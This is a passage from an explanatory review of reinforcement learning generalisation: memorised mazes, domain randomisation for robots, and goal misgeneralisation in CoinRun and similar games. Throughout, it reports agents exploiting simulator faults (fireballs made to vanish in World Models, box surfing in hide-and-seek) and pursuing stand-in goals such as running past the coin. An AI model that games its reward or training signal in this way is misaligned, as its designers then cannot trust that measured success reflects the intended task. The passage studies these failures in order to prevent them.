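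In a second version, they randomly made each object in a training maze good or bad, and kept that choice whenever the same maze came up again. An object's appearance then didn't indicate its value, so an agent could do well only by memorising each maze. The table gives the results for the simplest type of maze, averaged over the three best agents with convolutional networks, which are designed for images.

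| Training mazes | Ordinary rewards: training | Ordinary rewards: new mazes | Random rewards: training | Random rewards: new mazes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.1 | −0.1 | 2.1 | −0.6 |
| 100 | 2.1 | 1.2 | 2.1 | −0.6 |
| 1,000 | 2.1 | 2.0 | 2.0 | −0.1 |
| 10,000 | 2.1 | 2.1 | 1.2 | −0.1 |

All four groups scored perfectly in training with ordinary rewards, but their results in new mazes ranged from useless to perfect. With random rewards, the agents memorised 1,000 mazes almost completely.

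Zhang and colleagues then added sticky actions, random starting positions or both during training. This slightly improved the results in new mazes, but the agents could still memorise mazes with random rewards almost perfectly. A sticky action might carry an agent one square too far down a corridor, but the agent can see its new position. If it has memorised which way to go from most squares in that maze, rather than a fixed sequence of moves, it continues from there.

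Sticky actions also failed to reveal the problem after training. Zhang and colleagues trained agents without sticky actions or random starts, then tested them on the same mazes with one or both added. Agents trained on only 10 mazes kept their high scores, even though they failed in new mazes. At every level of stickiness, their results looked much like those of agents trained on 10,000 mazes. Zhang and colleagues therefore recommend keeping separate mazes for testing, even when the environment is already random.

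The amount of memorisation also depends on the network. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the convolutional networks with simpler ones that connect every input to every unit, agents trained on 1,000 mazes still scored perfectly in training, but their average reward in new mazes was 1.6, compared with 2.0 for the convolutional networks. Convolutional networks process an object the same way wherever it appears, which suits mazes where an object's value doesn't depend on its position.

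These results come from small grids, and the balance may differ elsewhere. Amy Zhang, Ballas and Pineau (2018), in *A Dissection of Overfitting and Generalization in Continuous Reinforcement Learning*, studied the same question in tasks with continuous states, such as positions and speeds. They found that memorisation was more of a problem in tasks they created in which the agent observes natural images. They too call for new benchmarks to study memorisation.

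### Turning a sequence into a policy

Memorised sequences can also be a useful first step. *First return, then explore* (Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues, 2021) uses them in Go-Explore, a method for games in which rewards are so rare that ordinary agents hardly ever find one. Go-Explore first looks for a good sequence in a deterministic game, then trains a policy that can cope with randomness.

During the search, Go-Explore keeps an archive of the situations it has reached, treating screens that look similar at low resolution as the same. It picks a situation from the archive, restores the game to exactly that point and takes random actions from there. If it reaches something new, or finds a better way to a known situation, it stores the sequence of actions that led there. Restoring a saved game avoids repeating a long series of difficult moves each time, but it means the result is a fixed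 action sequence.

In the second phase, the agent learns from these sequences as it would from human demonstrations, this time with sticky actions. The training method, the backward algorithm, starts the agent near the end of a successful game and moves the starting point earlier as the agent improves. When the agent practises each part of the game, it has already learned to play what follows.

Ecoffet and colleagues ran both phases on 11 difficult games. In seven of them, the final policy with sticky actions scored higher than the sequence from the search. In Montezuma's Revenge, the score rose from 24,758 to 43,791. Freeway stayed at its maximum of 34, and scores fell in three games, most of all in Gravitar, from 13,385 to 7,588. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of sticky actions, because the second phase also used sequences from 10 separate searches and optimised the score further.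 The results do show that a brittle sequence can be the starting point for a policy that no longer depends on exact repetition.

The search phase alone found sequences that scored better than humans in all 55 games that Ecoffet and colleagues tried. A high score in a deterministic Atari game is therefore weak evidence of skill, and results can depend on whether researchers use sticky actions. In Pitfall, some earlier algorithms had scored points in the deterministic game, but none had done so with sticky actions.

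Not everyone adopted the stricter rules. In *Human-level Atari 200x faster*, Kapturowski, Campos and colleagues (2022) credit Agent57 as the first agent to beat the average human score in all 57 games of a standard Atari set. Ecoffet and colleagues, whose method competed for the same milestone, object that Agent57's result came from easier and mostly deterministic conditions.

Even with sticky actions, Go-Explore's policies were trained and tested on the same games. Every room, key and trap in Montezuma's Revenge stayed in the same place, so the scores don't measure how well the agent would cope if someone moved a key to another room.

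## Noise in simulators against exploits of faulty physics

No simulator matches the real world exactly, so a robot trained in one always ends up in a different environment. The simulated floor may be too slippery, or a sensor may read slightly high. Training compares policies by their return in the simulator, so a policy that exploits such an error looks better than it is, and a long search is likely to find one that greatly increases its return this way.

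Suppose that the simulated runner's trick of jamming its foot into the floor earns 20 if the floor's stiffness lies in a narrow band and 0 otherwise, while ordinary running earns 10 at any stiffness. With one fixed stiffness inside the band, training favours the trick. If the designers draw the stiffness from a range ten times as wide as the band, the trick averages only 2. It would have to work in more than half of the draws to beat running. Varying the stiffness does not reduce the reward from a trick that works at every stiffness.

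### A T-maze without a junction

A method for doing this dates from the 1990s. Jakobi (1997), in *Evolutionary Robotics and the Radical Envelope of Noise Hypothesis*, evolved small neural networks to control real robots, testing them in simulation and breeding from those that scored well. He divided a simulator's features into two groups. The "base set" contains the interactions a controller is allowed to rely on, such as how the wheels respond to the motors. Everything else a controller could come to depend on, including anything the programmer made up to fill gaps, is an "implementation aspect".

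Implementation aspects should vary so much from trial to trial that a controller can succeed only by ignoring them. The base set should vary only slightly, by about as much as the designer thinks the model might be wrong, so that controllers learn to tolerate small inaccuracies.

Jakobi tried this with the Khepera, a wheeled robot 5.8 cm across whose infrared sensors detect objects within about 8 cm. The robot had to drive down a corridor, pass a light on its left or right, and turn towards that side at a T-junction. His simulator replaced the T-junction with two separate straight corridors. When the robot reached the end of the first, the program moved it into the middle of the second, facing the wall. Because the sensors have such a short range, a real T-maze and a plain corridor look the same to the robot almost everywhere. The main difference was at the junction, where the simulator had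 a solid wall behind the robot instead of the real maze's opening.

Jakobi therefore made the readings from that stretch of wall unreliable. In some trials the sensors returned their maximum value, in others a low value, and in others random numbers. A controller that steered by the imaginary wall would do well in some trials and badly in others. Each controller's score was its average over ten trials, so evolution favoured those that ignored the wall. He also varied the corridor's length and width and the robot's starting angle. He made smaller changes to the base set, such as raising or lowering a wheel's speed by up to 1 cm per second, which made the robot drift to one side.

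A suitable network evolved in about four hours of computing, whereas the same trials on a real robot would have taken more than 17 months. Jakobi then tested the network 60 times on the real Khepera, in corridors of three widths, and it succeeded every time. One corridor was 11 cm wide, although the simulated ones were never narrower than 13 cm. This is an impressive result for one controller in a simple maze, but Jakobi didn't evolve another controller without the variation for comparison.

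An earlier experiment gives better evidence about which kind of variation helps. In *Noise and The Reality Gap*, Jakobi, Husbands and Harvey evolved controllers for Khepera robots in simulators with different amounts of noise. Jakobi reports that when the simulator was noisier than the real robot, some controllers evolved to use the extra noise and failed badly on the real robot. A robot might, for instance, rely on sensor noise to get out of a corner. Although the noise was random from moment to moment, it was present in every trial, so controllers could evolve to depend on it. Jakobi concludes that designers should vary the simulator, including its noise level, between trials.

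Sticky actions are also reliable in this sense, since their probability is the same in every game. This matters less for Atari agents because researchers normally use the same probability when testing them.

Jakobi's second robot had to use a camera to steer towards a white triangle instead of a white square, under lamps that flashed at different rates. Controllers evolved on the real robot in steady light were about 80 percent reliable, but they failed completely under the flashing lamps. In the new simulator, pixels showing a black wall could have any brightness from 0 to 13, and pixels showing a shape had a brightness of 14 or 15. Pixels showing the floor or ceiling could have any brightness, so relying on them gave controllers no advantage. Jakobi reports that controllers evolved in this simulator were extremely robust on the real robot.

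In his view, the hardest part of the method is finding the implementation aspects, which are often accidental and easy to overlook. A designer can also vary too much, and then no reliable controller evolves. The right amount is still hard to determine. Carvalho and Nolfi (2022), in *The Role of Morphological Variation in Evolutionary Robotics*, write that the field lacked methods for choosing suitable ranges for a robot's starting state and sensor noise.

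### Random textures and random physics

Domain randomisation applies similar ideas to deep neural networks. In *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks*, Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017) trained a network to locate objects using only simulated pictures with random, unrealistic textures. It was accurate to 1.5 cm on real pictures, enough for a robot to pick objects out of clutter. They reasoned that if the simulated pictures vary enough, a real picture may look to the network like another variation.

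*Unsupervised Feature Learning for Manipulation with Contrastive Domain Randomization* (2021) gives a formal version of the argument. Let x be what matters in a picture, such as an object's position, and let e be what doesn't, such as its texture. Together they produce the observation o(x, e). If y is the correct answer and ℓ measures the network's error, training minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_{e}\,\mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{y \mid x,e}\left[\ell\big(o(x,e),\,y\big)\right]$$

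If y doesn't depend on e, a network gains nothing on average by using the texture. Training therefore encourages it to ignore texture, as Jakobi's controllers ignored the imaginary wall.

In *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (2019), Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues later trained two networks to estimate a cube's position and orientation from three cameras, one with randomisation and one without. Without randomisation, the average error in orientation was 4.0 degrees on simulated pictures and 128.8 degrees on real ones. With randomisation, the errors were 6.5 and 7.8 degrees, so a comparison in simulation alone would have favoured the network that did far worse on real pictures.

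Physics is harder to randomise than texture because the right action often depends on it. A robot has to push a heavy object harder than a light one, so it can't ignore weight. In *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robotic Control with Dynamics Randomization*, Peng, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2017) trained policies to adapt to different physics. Their robot arm had to push an object to a given place. After training only in simulation, it performed about as well on the real task as in simulation, and it tolerated large calibration errors.

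If a policy can't adapt, wide variation in the simulator can make it too cautious. Suppose a walking robot with a fast gait earns a reward of 10 on a floor with good grip and 0 on a slippery one, while a slow gait earns 6 on both. If more than 40 percent of the simulated floors are slippery and the robot can't tell them apart, it does best to walk slowly everywhere. On a real floor with good grip, it then earns 6 instead of 10. A robot with memory could avoid this loss by judging the grip from its first few steps.

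### Widening the ranges automatically

Akkaya and colleagues at OpenAI wanted a robot hand to turn the faces of a Rubik's Cube. Ordinary software chose which faces to turn, and the policy had to carry out the moves without dropping the cube. In an earlier project on turning a plain block, they had set the ranges for domain randomisation manually and adjusted them after tests on the robot. For the cube, they instead used automatic domain randomisation, which widens each range as the policy improves.

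The simulator has d adjustable parameters, such as friction and the size of the cube. Parameter i has a lower limit $\phi_i^L$ and an upper limit $\phi_i^H$, and the simulator draws a value uniformly between them. The algorithm works as follows:

1. At the start, both limits equal a value based on measurements of the real robot, so there is only one version of the environment.
2. In most episodes, the simulator draws every parameter from its current range, and the policy trains on the result.
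3. In the remaining episodes, the algorithm runs a boundary test. It picks one parameter at random, sets it to its lower or upper limit, and draws the others as usual. It then records how many times the policy succeeds.
4. Once a limit has enough results, the algorithm averages them. If the average is above a high threshold, it moves the limit outwards by a fixed step. If the average is below a low threshold, it moves the limit inwards. Otherwise it leaves the limit alone.

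By the end of training, simulated gravity ranged from 6 to 14 metres per second squared. Real gravity stays at about 9.8, but a policy that copes with the whole range can't depend on the simulator's exact value. However, each boundary test sets only one parameter to its limit, so a range can widen even if the policy fails when several parameters are extreme at once.

The algorithm also adjusts only the parameters its designers have listed. Akkaya and colleagues included delays in the robot's actions and slack in its motors, neither of which their physics engine modelled. They added disturbances generated by random neural networks to stand in for physical effects they hadn't thought of.

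They measured the overall width of the ranges as

$$\mathcal{H} = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d} \log\left(\phi_i^H - \phi_i^L\right)$$

which they call entropy. Raising it by 1 makes the ranges about 2.7 times as wide, in the sense of a geometric mean.

The main comparison used the simpler task of turning a block to a series of target orientations. A trial ended when the hand dropped the block, ran out of time or reached 50 targets. The table shows the average number of targets reached per trial, over 500 simulated trials and 10 real ones. The ± figures are standard errors.

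| How the designers set the ranges | Entropy | Simulation | Real hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| By hand | −0.348 | 42.5 | 2.7 ± 1.1 |
| Automatically, small | −0.881 | 21.0 | 1.4 ± 0.9 |
| Automatically, medium | −0.135 | 34.4 | 3.2 ± 1.2 |
| Automatically, large | 0.126 | 40.5 | 13.3 ± 3.6 |
| Automatically, XL | 0.305 | 45.0 | 16.0 ± 4.0 |
| Automatically, XXL | 0.393 | 46.7 | 32.0 ± 6.4 |

(For the policy trained with hand-set ranges, the entropy is an estimate of the widest ranges it could handle.)

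The fairest comparison is between the hand-set ranges and the large automatic ones, because both policies trained for just under 14 days with otherwise the same settings. They did about equally well in simulation, where the tests used the hand-set ranges, but the policy trained with the automatic ranges did about five times as well on the real hand. The rest of the table is harder to interpret, because the improvement from the small to the XXL version can't all be due to wider ranges. The ranges became about 3.6 times as wide, but the policies also trained for longer, and the last two used more computing power.

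Transfer can also get worse when the equipment changes. A policy from the earlier project had averaged 18.8 targets on the real hand. When Akkaya and colleagues tested the same policy again, it averaged only 4.0, presumably because they had changed the hand and the simulator.

On the Rubik's Cube, a policy trained with manually set ranges averaged 1.8 successful moves. The best policy trained with automatically set ranges averaged 26.8 of the 43 moves needed for a fully scrambled cube. It completed all 43 in two trials out of ten and at least half of them in six. These results relied on a cube with built-in sensors that measured how far each face had turned. With cameras alone, the average fell to 12.8 and the robot hand never completed all 43 moves. Training took several months and the equivalent of about 13,000 years of experience.

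Starting with narrow ranges also made learning faster. Akkaya and colleagues trained policies from scratch on four fixed sets of ranges, and training took longer on wider ranges. They suspect that wide enough ranges would make a hard task impossible to learn from scratch. Jakobi similarly warned that too much variation would stop reliable controllers from evolving.

### A policy that recognises its simulator

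The hand's policy was a recurrent network, which has a memory because it updates an internal state at every step. Akkaya and colleagues expected the policy to use this memory to infer what kind of simulator it was in. To test this, they had it flip the cube 50 times in a row in each of 10,000 simulated trials. The time per flip levelled off at about 4 seconds, roughly 1.6 seconds less than the first flip took.

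Part of that improvement did not come from learning, because each trial began with the cube in a random and often awkward position. Tests later in the trial were more informative. After the 10th and 30th flips, Akkaya and colleagues erased the policy's memory, redrew all the physical parameters or disabled a random joint in the hand. Flips slowed after each kind of disturbance and then sped up again. Erasing the memory did not change the cube or the physics, so that slowdown must have come from the lost information.

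Akkaya and colleagues also trained a second, small network to predict from the policy's memory whether a parameter was above or below its average. At the start of a trial, its predictions were no better than chance. Within seconds, they were more than 80 percent accurate for the cube's size, but little better than chance for the cube's weight in the Rubik's Cube task. The researchers think size affects the difficulty of turning a face more than weight does.

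A policy that recognises the draw can save an exploit for the draws where it works. This is less of a problem for a robot than for an agent that stays in the simulator, because a trick used only when simulated gravity is very low does no harm on Earth. But an exploit could still do harm if the real world resembles a draw in which it worked.

### Monsters that never fire

The robot experiments show that randomised training can improve transfer, but they don't test whether adding noise removes a particular exploit. Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) come closer in *World Models*. They trained an agent in a neural-network simulator, saw it exploit the simulator's errors, and measured its performance in the real game after training at five levels of simulator noise.

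The game was a scenario from VizDoom, a research platform based on the shooting game *Doom*. Monsters on the far side of a room throw fireballs, and the agent earns 1 point for every time step it survives, up to 2,100. An average of more than 750 counts as solving the game. Ha and Schmidhuber recorded 10,000 episodes of random play and used them to train two networks. The first compressed each frame into 64 numbers, and the second predicted the next compressed frame and whether the agent would die. They then used the second network as the simulator and evolved a very simple controller with 1,088 parameters inside it.

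In early experiments, the controller learned to move in a way that kept the simulated monsters from firing in some episodes. When a fireball began to form, the agent could make it disappear by moving. This was not possible in the real game. The simulator had learned only from random play, so its predictions could be badly wrong when the agent behaved differently. The controller could also observe the simulator's internal state, which Ha and Schmidhuber compare to giving a player access to the game engine's memory.

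They made the exploit harder by adding randomness. The simulator doesn't predict a single next frame but gives a probability to each of several kinds of outcome, such as a monster firing or not firing, and then picks one at random. A setting called the temperature, τ, controls how random the choice is. The usual method is to raise each probability to the power 1/τ and rescale the results so that they add up to 1. If a monster has a 10 percent chance of firing at τ = 1, the chance becomes

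$$\frac{0.1^{1/\tau}}{0.1^{1/\tau} + 0.9^{1/\tau}}$$

This is about 16 percent at τ = 1.3, 1.2 percent at τ = 0.5, and less than one in a billion at τ = 0.1. A higher temperature also makes the fireballs' paths less predictable.

Ha and Schmidhuber trained controllers at five temperatures and tested each in 100 episodes of the real game. The ± figures show how much scores varied between episodes.

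| Temperature τ | Score in the learned simulator | Score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 ± 140 | 193 ± 58 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 ± 277 | 196 ± 50 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 ± 690 | 868 ± 511 |
| 1.15 | 918 ± 546 | 1,092 ± 556 |
| 1.30 | 732 ± 269 | 753 ± 139 |
| Random play | | 210 ± 108 |

At the two lowest temperatures, the controllers scored almost the maximum in the simulator and slightly less than random play in the real game. But the clever movements don't necessarily explain these results. At τ = 0.1, the monsters never fired no matter what the agent did, so it had nothing to exploit and no reason to learn to dodge.

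The higher temperatures give better evidence about the exploit. At τ = 1, the agent scored 277 lower in the real game than in the simulator, whereas at τ = 1.15 it scored 174 higher. Ha and Schmidhuber conclude that randomness makes exploits harder to find. This is plausible because a movement that stops a fireball only some of the time is less useful. But a higher temperature also makes the simulator harder in general, which would lower the simulator score relative to the real-game score even if the agent had no exploit. Counting how often the monsters stopped firing at each temperature would distinguish between the two explanations.

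Raising τ from 1.15 to 1.3 lowered the average real score by 31 percent, to just above the threshold of 750. The scores also varied much less, which Ha and Schmidhuber attribute to a less risky strategy. Such a strategy could be worthwhile for a robot that breaks when it fails, but here it shortened the agent's survival time by about a third. The result fits Jakobi's warning about noise that is present in every trial, because the controller had adapted to a more erratic game than the real one.

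Scores in the simulator fell steadily as the temperature rose, so nobody could have used them to choose the best temperature. Ha and Schmidhuber had to test in the real game to find that 1.15 worked best. In robotics, real-world tests are slow and expensive, and avoiding them is one of the main reasons to use a simulator.

### Box surfing

An exploit can survive extensive randomisation if none of it affects the fault it relies on. In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) trained two teams to play hide-and-seek in a simulated arena with boxes and ramps. At each step, the hiders earned 1 if all of them were out of sight and lost 1 if a seeker could see any of them, and the seekers received the opposite reward. Agents could grab objects and lock them in place, and the hiders had time to prepare before the seekers could move.

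The teams went through six stages. They began by running and chasing, and then the hiders learned to build forts out of boxes. Next, the seekers learned to climb in using ramps, so the hiders learned to take the ramps away and lock them. After 380 million episodes, the seekers learned to drag a box to a locked ramp, climb onto the box and ride it to the fort. In the sixth stage, the hiders learned to lock all the boxes first.

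In what Baker and colleagues call box surfing, an agent stands on a box, grabs it and moves, and the box moves with it. This works because the simulator lets an agent move by applying a force to itself, whether or not it is touching the ground. A real person can't cross a room this way. OpenAI acknowledged that it hadn't known the environment supported some of the strategies, and Baker and colleagues list surfing among the unwanted behaviours that exploit small inaccuracies in the design.

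The environment was already heavily randomised. The table shows what varied in the main version and in six simpler versions, and how many of the six stages appeared in each.

| Agents per team | Boxes | Box shapes | Starting positions | Walls | Stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | 3–9 | Random | Random | Random | 6 |
| 1 | 3–9 | Random | Random | Random | 6 |
| 1 | 7 | Fixed | Random | Random | 6 |
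| 1–3 | 3–9 | Random | Random | None | 4 |
| 1 | 3–9 | Random | Random | None | 2 |
| 1 | 7 | Fixed | Random | None | 2 |
| 1 | 7 | Fixed | Fixed | None | 2 |

None of these features changes the movement rule. A seeker could surf on a box of any shape, from any starting position and past any arrangement of walls, so the exploit worked in essentially every draw that contained an unlocked box and a ramp. For the runner, the equivalent would be varying the floor's colour but not its stiffness.

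Randomisation even seems to have helped the seekers discover surfing, the fifth stage, which appeared only in the versions with random walls. Baker and colleagues conclude that varying the environment helps new strategies emerge. But the other versions had no walls at all, so the comparison doesn't show whether the seekers needed varied walls or just some walls. Either way, variation that makes agents more capable can also make them better at finding faults.

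Varying the physics might have prevented some of the other exploits. Packt Hub reports that seekers learned to launch themselves into the air by running at a wall with a ramp at the right angle. Because this trick needs a precise angle, it probably also depends on how the simulator handles collisions, so random changes to friction or bounciness could make it unreliable. Surfing would still work under most such changes, because the agent could still push itself along without touching the floor.

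The hiders' defence only partly worked. Their reward kept falling after they learned to lock the boxes, and Baker and colleagues think that teams of one or two often didn't have time to lock them all. Designers who know about the fault can remove it by letting agents push only when they are touching the floor. Applying this rule in only some episodes would be less effective, because the seekers have memory and could first test a box to see whether the rule applies, like the agent that checks for a hidden loop.

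## Generated levels, and the features left unvaried

Procedural generation builds each level from a number called a random seed, and a given seed always produces the same level. Researchers can therefore train an agent on one set of seeds and test it on others.

Training an agent on enough generated levels works well against memorisation, but a generator varies only the features its designers programmed it to vary. If the goal always stands in the same place, or killing a monster always earns points, the agent can rely on it however many levels are generated.

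### Separate seeds for training and testing

To measure the generalisation gap, researchers compare an agent's average return on the training seeds with its average on many new ones.

Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2018), in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, built the platform game CoinRun to measure this gap. The agent starts at the far left of a level and must reach a coin at the far right. It dies if it touches a monster or another obstacle, and the coin is the only reward. The level generator picks one of three difficulty settings, which affects the number of sections, their length and height, and how often obstacles appear.

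Cobbe and colleagues trained separate agents on sets of 100 to 16,000 levels, and another on an unlimited supply. Each agent trained for 256 million steps, and the researchers repeated the experiment with five different sets of levels. The agent with the unlimited supply encountered about 2 million levels. If the other agents' episodes were about as long, an agent with 100 levels played each one roughly 20,000 times, while an agent with 16,000 levels played each one about 125 times.

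The table shows the percentage of levels in which the agents got the coin. The researchers used two convolutional networks, a small one with three layers and a deeper one.

| Training levels | Small network: training levels | Small network: new levels | Deeper network: training levels | Deeper network: new levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.5 | 66.8 | 99.4 | 66.6 |
| 500 | 97.9 | 70.5 | 99.2 | 80.3 |
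| 1,000 | 95.7 | 72.5 | 97.7 | 84.8 |
| 4,000 | 90.2 | 78.4 | 97.7 | 95.9 |
| 16,000 | 89.2 | 87.6 | 98.0 | 97.8 |
| Unlimited | 90.9 | 90.0 | 98.1 | 98.3 |

With 100 training levels, both networks did about 33 percentage points worse on new levels than in training. The deeper network's gap was less than 2 points at 4,000 levels and almost zero at 16,000. The small network's gap also fell to less than 2 points at 16,000 levels, but about a third of that reduction came from doing worse in training.

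Other tasks needed many more levels. In random mazes where the agent could see only the squares around it, and so had to remember where it had been, the gap was still about 12 points with 16,000 training mazes and disappeared only with 128,000.

Cobbe and colleagues also tried to reduce the gap without adding levels. Using 500 CoinRun levels, they tested several methods from image recognition, including one that covers parts of the picture with randomly coloured rectangles, much like domain randomisation. All of these helped, but replacing some of the agent's actions with random ones helped more, as did rewarding the agent for choosing its actions more randomly. Sticky actions had helped less in Zhang and colleagues' small mazes, where they improved results on new mazes only slightly. Cobbe and colleagues expect the benefit of added randomness to differ considerably between environments.

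### Sixteen games and one fixed sequence

*Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2019) extended this work with the Procgen benchmark, a set of 16 games that includes CoinRun. Its generators vary each level's layout, its images, and where and when objects appear. Nothing is random once a level has started, so all the variation comes from the seed.

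Agents trained on between 100 and 100,000 levels of each game for 200 million steps. In almost every game, agents trained on few levels did much better on those levels than on new ones, and they needed up to 10,000 training levels to close the gap. In many games, adding levels beyond a certain point also improved training scores. Cobbe and colleagues think this is because the levels vary in difficulty, so an agent can learn skills in easy levels that help it in harder ones.

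They also tested agents on varied levels that always came in the same order, a setup that resembles training on an ordinary Atari game. Each episode began on the first level of a fixed sequence. The agent moved on when it completed a level, and the episode ended when it failed. In most games, agents became competent on the first several levels but rarely got past the twentieth. When the researchers then put random levels in the sequence, almost nothing the agents had learned helped them.

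Cobbe and colleagues trained three versions of the deeper network on 500 levels per game, the largest with about 16 times as many parameters as the smallest. The larger versions learned faster and did better on new levels. The small network, which had done reasonably well in CoinRun, almost completely failed to train on the full set of games. In a few games, the gap between performance on training levels and new levels was small only because agents did badly on both.

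### Agents that ran past the coin

An agent can close the gap between training and test performance in CoinRun by learning to get the coin or by learning to run to the right. The coin is always at the right-hand end in both training and test levels, so the two policies earn the same reward and can't be distinguished by testing on new seeds.

Langosco and colleagues moved the coin to test whether agents had learned to seek it or to run to the end of the level. They trained agents on 100,000 levels with the coin at the end, many more than Cobbe and colleagues had needed to close the gap between performance on training levels and on new ones. They then put the coin in a random place that the agent could reach. The agents still avoided obstacles skilfully, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

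To see why so many levels didn't help, split the context c into two parts: u, which covers everything the generator varies, and v, the position of the coin. Training aims at

$$\mathbb{E}_{u}\left[J(\pi; u, v_{\text{end}})\right]$$

Two policies that behave the same way whenever the coin is at the end have the same average here, however many values of u the agent encounters. The agents could learn a great deal about monsters, lava and platforms from the levels, but not whether the reward came from the coin or from reaching the end, so the network and the training algorithm determined which policy they learned. Langosco and colleagues suggest that training tends to favour a stand-in goal that is simpler to recognise than the real one, or that gives the agent feedback more often.

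Scores in the changed levels can hide how completely an agent ignores the coin, because an agent running right often touches it by accident. In a replication, *CoinRun* (2023), a standard agent got the moved coin in 59.1 percent of levels, and a baseline agent got it in 55.5 percent. The replication suggests that the standard agent did better just because it was better at avoiding monsters and lava. Langosco and colleagues found that their agents missed the coin slightly less often than an agent that couldn't see it would have, so the coin may have influenced them slightly.

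Langosco and colleagues then examined what the agents had learned. Their training algorithm used a policy and a critic, which estimates how much reward the agent can expect from its current position. On 950 images, the critic's estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and adding a coin made no clear difference. The critic seemed to respond to the wall beside which the coin had always stood. When the researchers let agents pass through this wall, all 114 that reached it kept running right, past the place where the critic's estimate was highest. The coin, the wall and the right-hand end had always appeared together in training, and the policy and the critic had come to depend on different ones.

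### Moving a few coins during training

The researchers also trained agents with the coin placed randomly in some levels. Doing this in just 2 percent of levels greatly reduced how often agents missed the coin and ran to the end, and larger shares reduced it further.

Two percent of 100,000 levels is 2,000, and running right probably fails in fewer than half of these, if agents get the coin by accident about as often as in the replication. Under 1 percent of all training levels would then give an agent any reason to look for the coin. That can be enough, because an agent that watches for the coin as it runs right loses no time when the coin is at the end.

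Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment with the coin placed anywhere in the last fifth of each training level, and this was enough for the agent to find coins anywhere in a level. Langosco and colleagues had less success with a similar change in mazes where a mouse had learned to go to the top right corner instead of to the cheese. Varying the cheese's position within a region around the corner helped, but the mouse still relied on the corner until the region was quite large.

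The difference may be due to the shape of the levels. In CoinRun, an agent that runs right passes most of the places a coin could be, so it only has to learn to collect coins that are nearby. In a maze, the route to the top right corner misses most other squares. A mouse that goes to that corner and then looks around does well in training, but it never gets close to cheese in the opposite corner. If this explanation is right, Shah and colleagues' agent may not have learned to search for coins, even though it found them throughout the level.

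### Telling a wrong goal from a lack of skill

Running past the coin is a different failure from getting stuck in a new level. In simple environments, Langosco and colleagues can distinguish the two mathematically. They compare two explanations for a trajectory τ: that it came from an agent trying to reach some goal, or that it came from a "device", a simple rule that reacts to whatever is in front of it. The probability of the trajectory under each explanation is

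$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) = \sum_{R} p(\tau \mid R)\,\eta(R), \qquad p_{\text{dev}}(\tau) = \sum_{d} p(\tau \mid d)\,\eta(d)$$

The first sum runs over possible reward functions R and the second over possible devices d. In both, η is how likely each possibility is before anyone observes the agent. If the policy earns little reward in the new environment and the first probability is higher on average, the failure counts as goal misgeneralisation.

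Langosco and colleagues tested the method on a 20 by 20 grid. The possible goals were all the squares the agent could reach, and the possible devices were rules that choose the next move according to the type of square directly ahead. They then produced several kinds of path. Some went efficiently to where the goal had been in training, and the method gave these a probability of more than 99.9 percent of coming from an agent, as high as for paths that reached the real goal. The probability was about 7 percent for paths from a policy that had memorised a single route and moved randomly elsewhere.

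The method can therefore distinguish an agent that pursues a wrong goal from one that only follows a fixed sequence of actions. But it needs a list of possible goals, and the calculation quickly becomes impractical as environments get larger. In games such as CoinRun, the researchers instead inferred goals from how the agents behaved when particular features changed.

### Coloured lines and too many keys

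Varying one feature can still leave two others that always occur together. In a second maze experiment, the goal was a yellow diagonal line that could appear anywhere, so the agent could not rely on its location. At test time, the maze contained a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. Excluding cases where it had to pass through the red line first, the agent went to the gem in 89 percent of 102 cases. In training, the goal had always been both yellow and a line, so the agent could not learn from the reward which of the two mattered. The designers would have to decide that and then include levels where the colour and the shape belong to different objects.

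An agent can learn the wrong goal even when the features don't coincide perfectly. Langosco and colleagues also trained agents in mazes with keys and chests, where each chest uses up one key and only opening a chest earns reward. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so every key was valuable. The test mazes reversed this ratio, which made half of the keys useless, but agents routinely collected all of them before opening the last chests. Some tried to reach the pictures of the keys they already held, which the game displays in a corner of the screen, and never opened the remaining chests.

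Langosco and colleagues think agents learned to value keys because they encountered keys more often than they opened chests. An agent that seeks as many keys as possible and sometimes visits a chest does well when keys are scarce.

Collecting useless keys may also reduce the reward too little for training to correct it quickly. Abdel Sadek and colleagues built a version in which most levels had 3 keys and 10 chests, and the levels that distinguish the two goals had 10 keys and 3 chests. Suppose each of the 7 useless keys in such a level takes 10 steps to fetch, and the agent collects them all before it opens the last chest. With Langosco and colleagues' discount factor of 0.999, the 70-step delay reduces the value of that chest by about 7 percent, or just over 2 percent of the reward for all three chests. In CoinRun, an agent that misses the coin loses the entire reward. This could help explain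 why Abdel Sadek and colleagues had to make about 10 percent of levels different, when 2 percent had been enough to make a large difference in CoinRun.

### New dungeons, the same score

NetHack, a text-based game from 1987, varies far more than CoinRun does. To win, or "ascend", players have to descend through about 50 dungeon levels, retrieve an amulet and return to the surface. Every game has a new dungeon, and a player who dies has to start again in another one.

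*Insights from the NeurIPS 2021 NetHack Challenge* (Hambro, Mohanty and colleagues, 2022) describes the results of a 2021 competition to build programs that could win NetHack. The organisers received 631 submissions and tested each finalist's entries in 4,096 games. They changed the character's race and role from game to game so that a program couldn't specialise in one character. They ranked entries by number of games won, then by median in-game score, then by mean score. No entry came close to winning a game, so in practice the median score decided the ranking.

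Score is usually a good sign of progress when people play. A player can win with as few as 12,200 points, but the average winning game earns 6.98 million. According to *The NetHack Learning Environment* (2020), which introduced the software used in the competition, points in the early game come mainly from killing monsters and descending to new levels. But descending also exposes a weak character to monsters that can kill it.

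Several entries kept their characters on the top levels, where they could earn points in relative safety. Dharna and colleagues write that high-scoring agents "learned" to camp there and kill monsters repeatedly, but Hambro and colleagues describe the restriction as intentional. The top three entries were hand-coded programs that did no learning. The best entry with a neural network also seems to have kept to the first level, but the network controlled only the fighting, and the developers wrote the rules for exploring the dungeon. The competition is therefore stronger evidence of what the score favoured than of what reinforcement learning would discover on its own.

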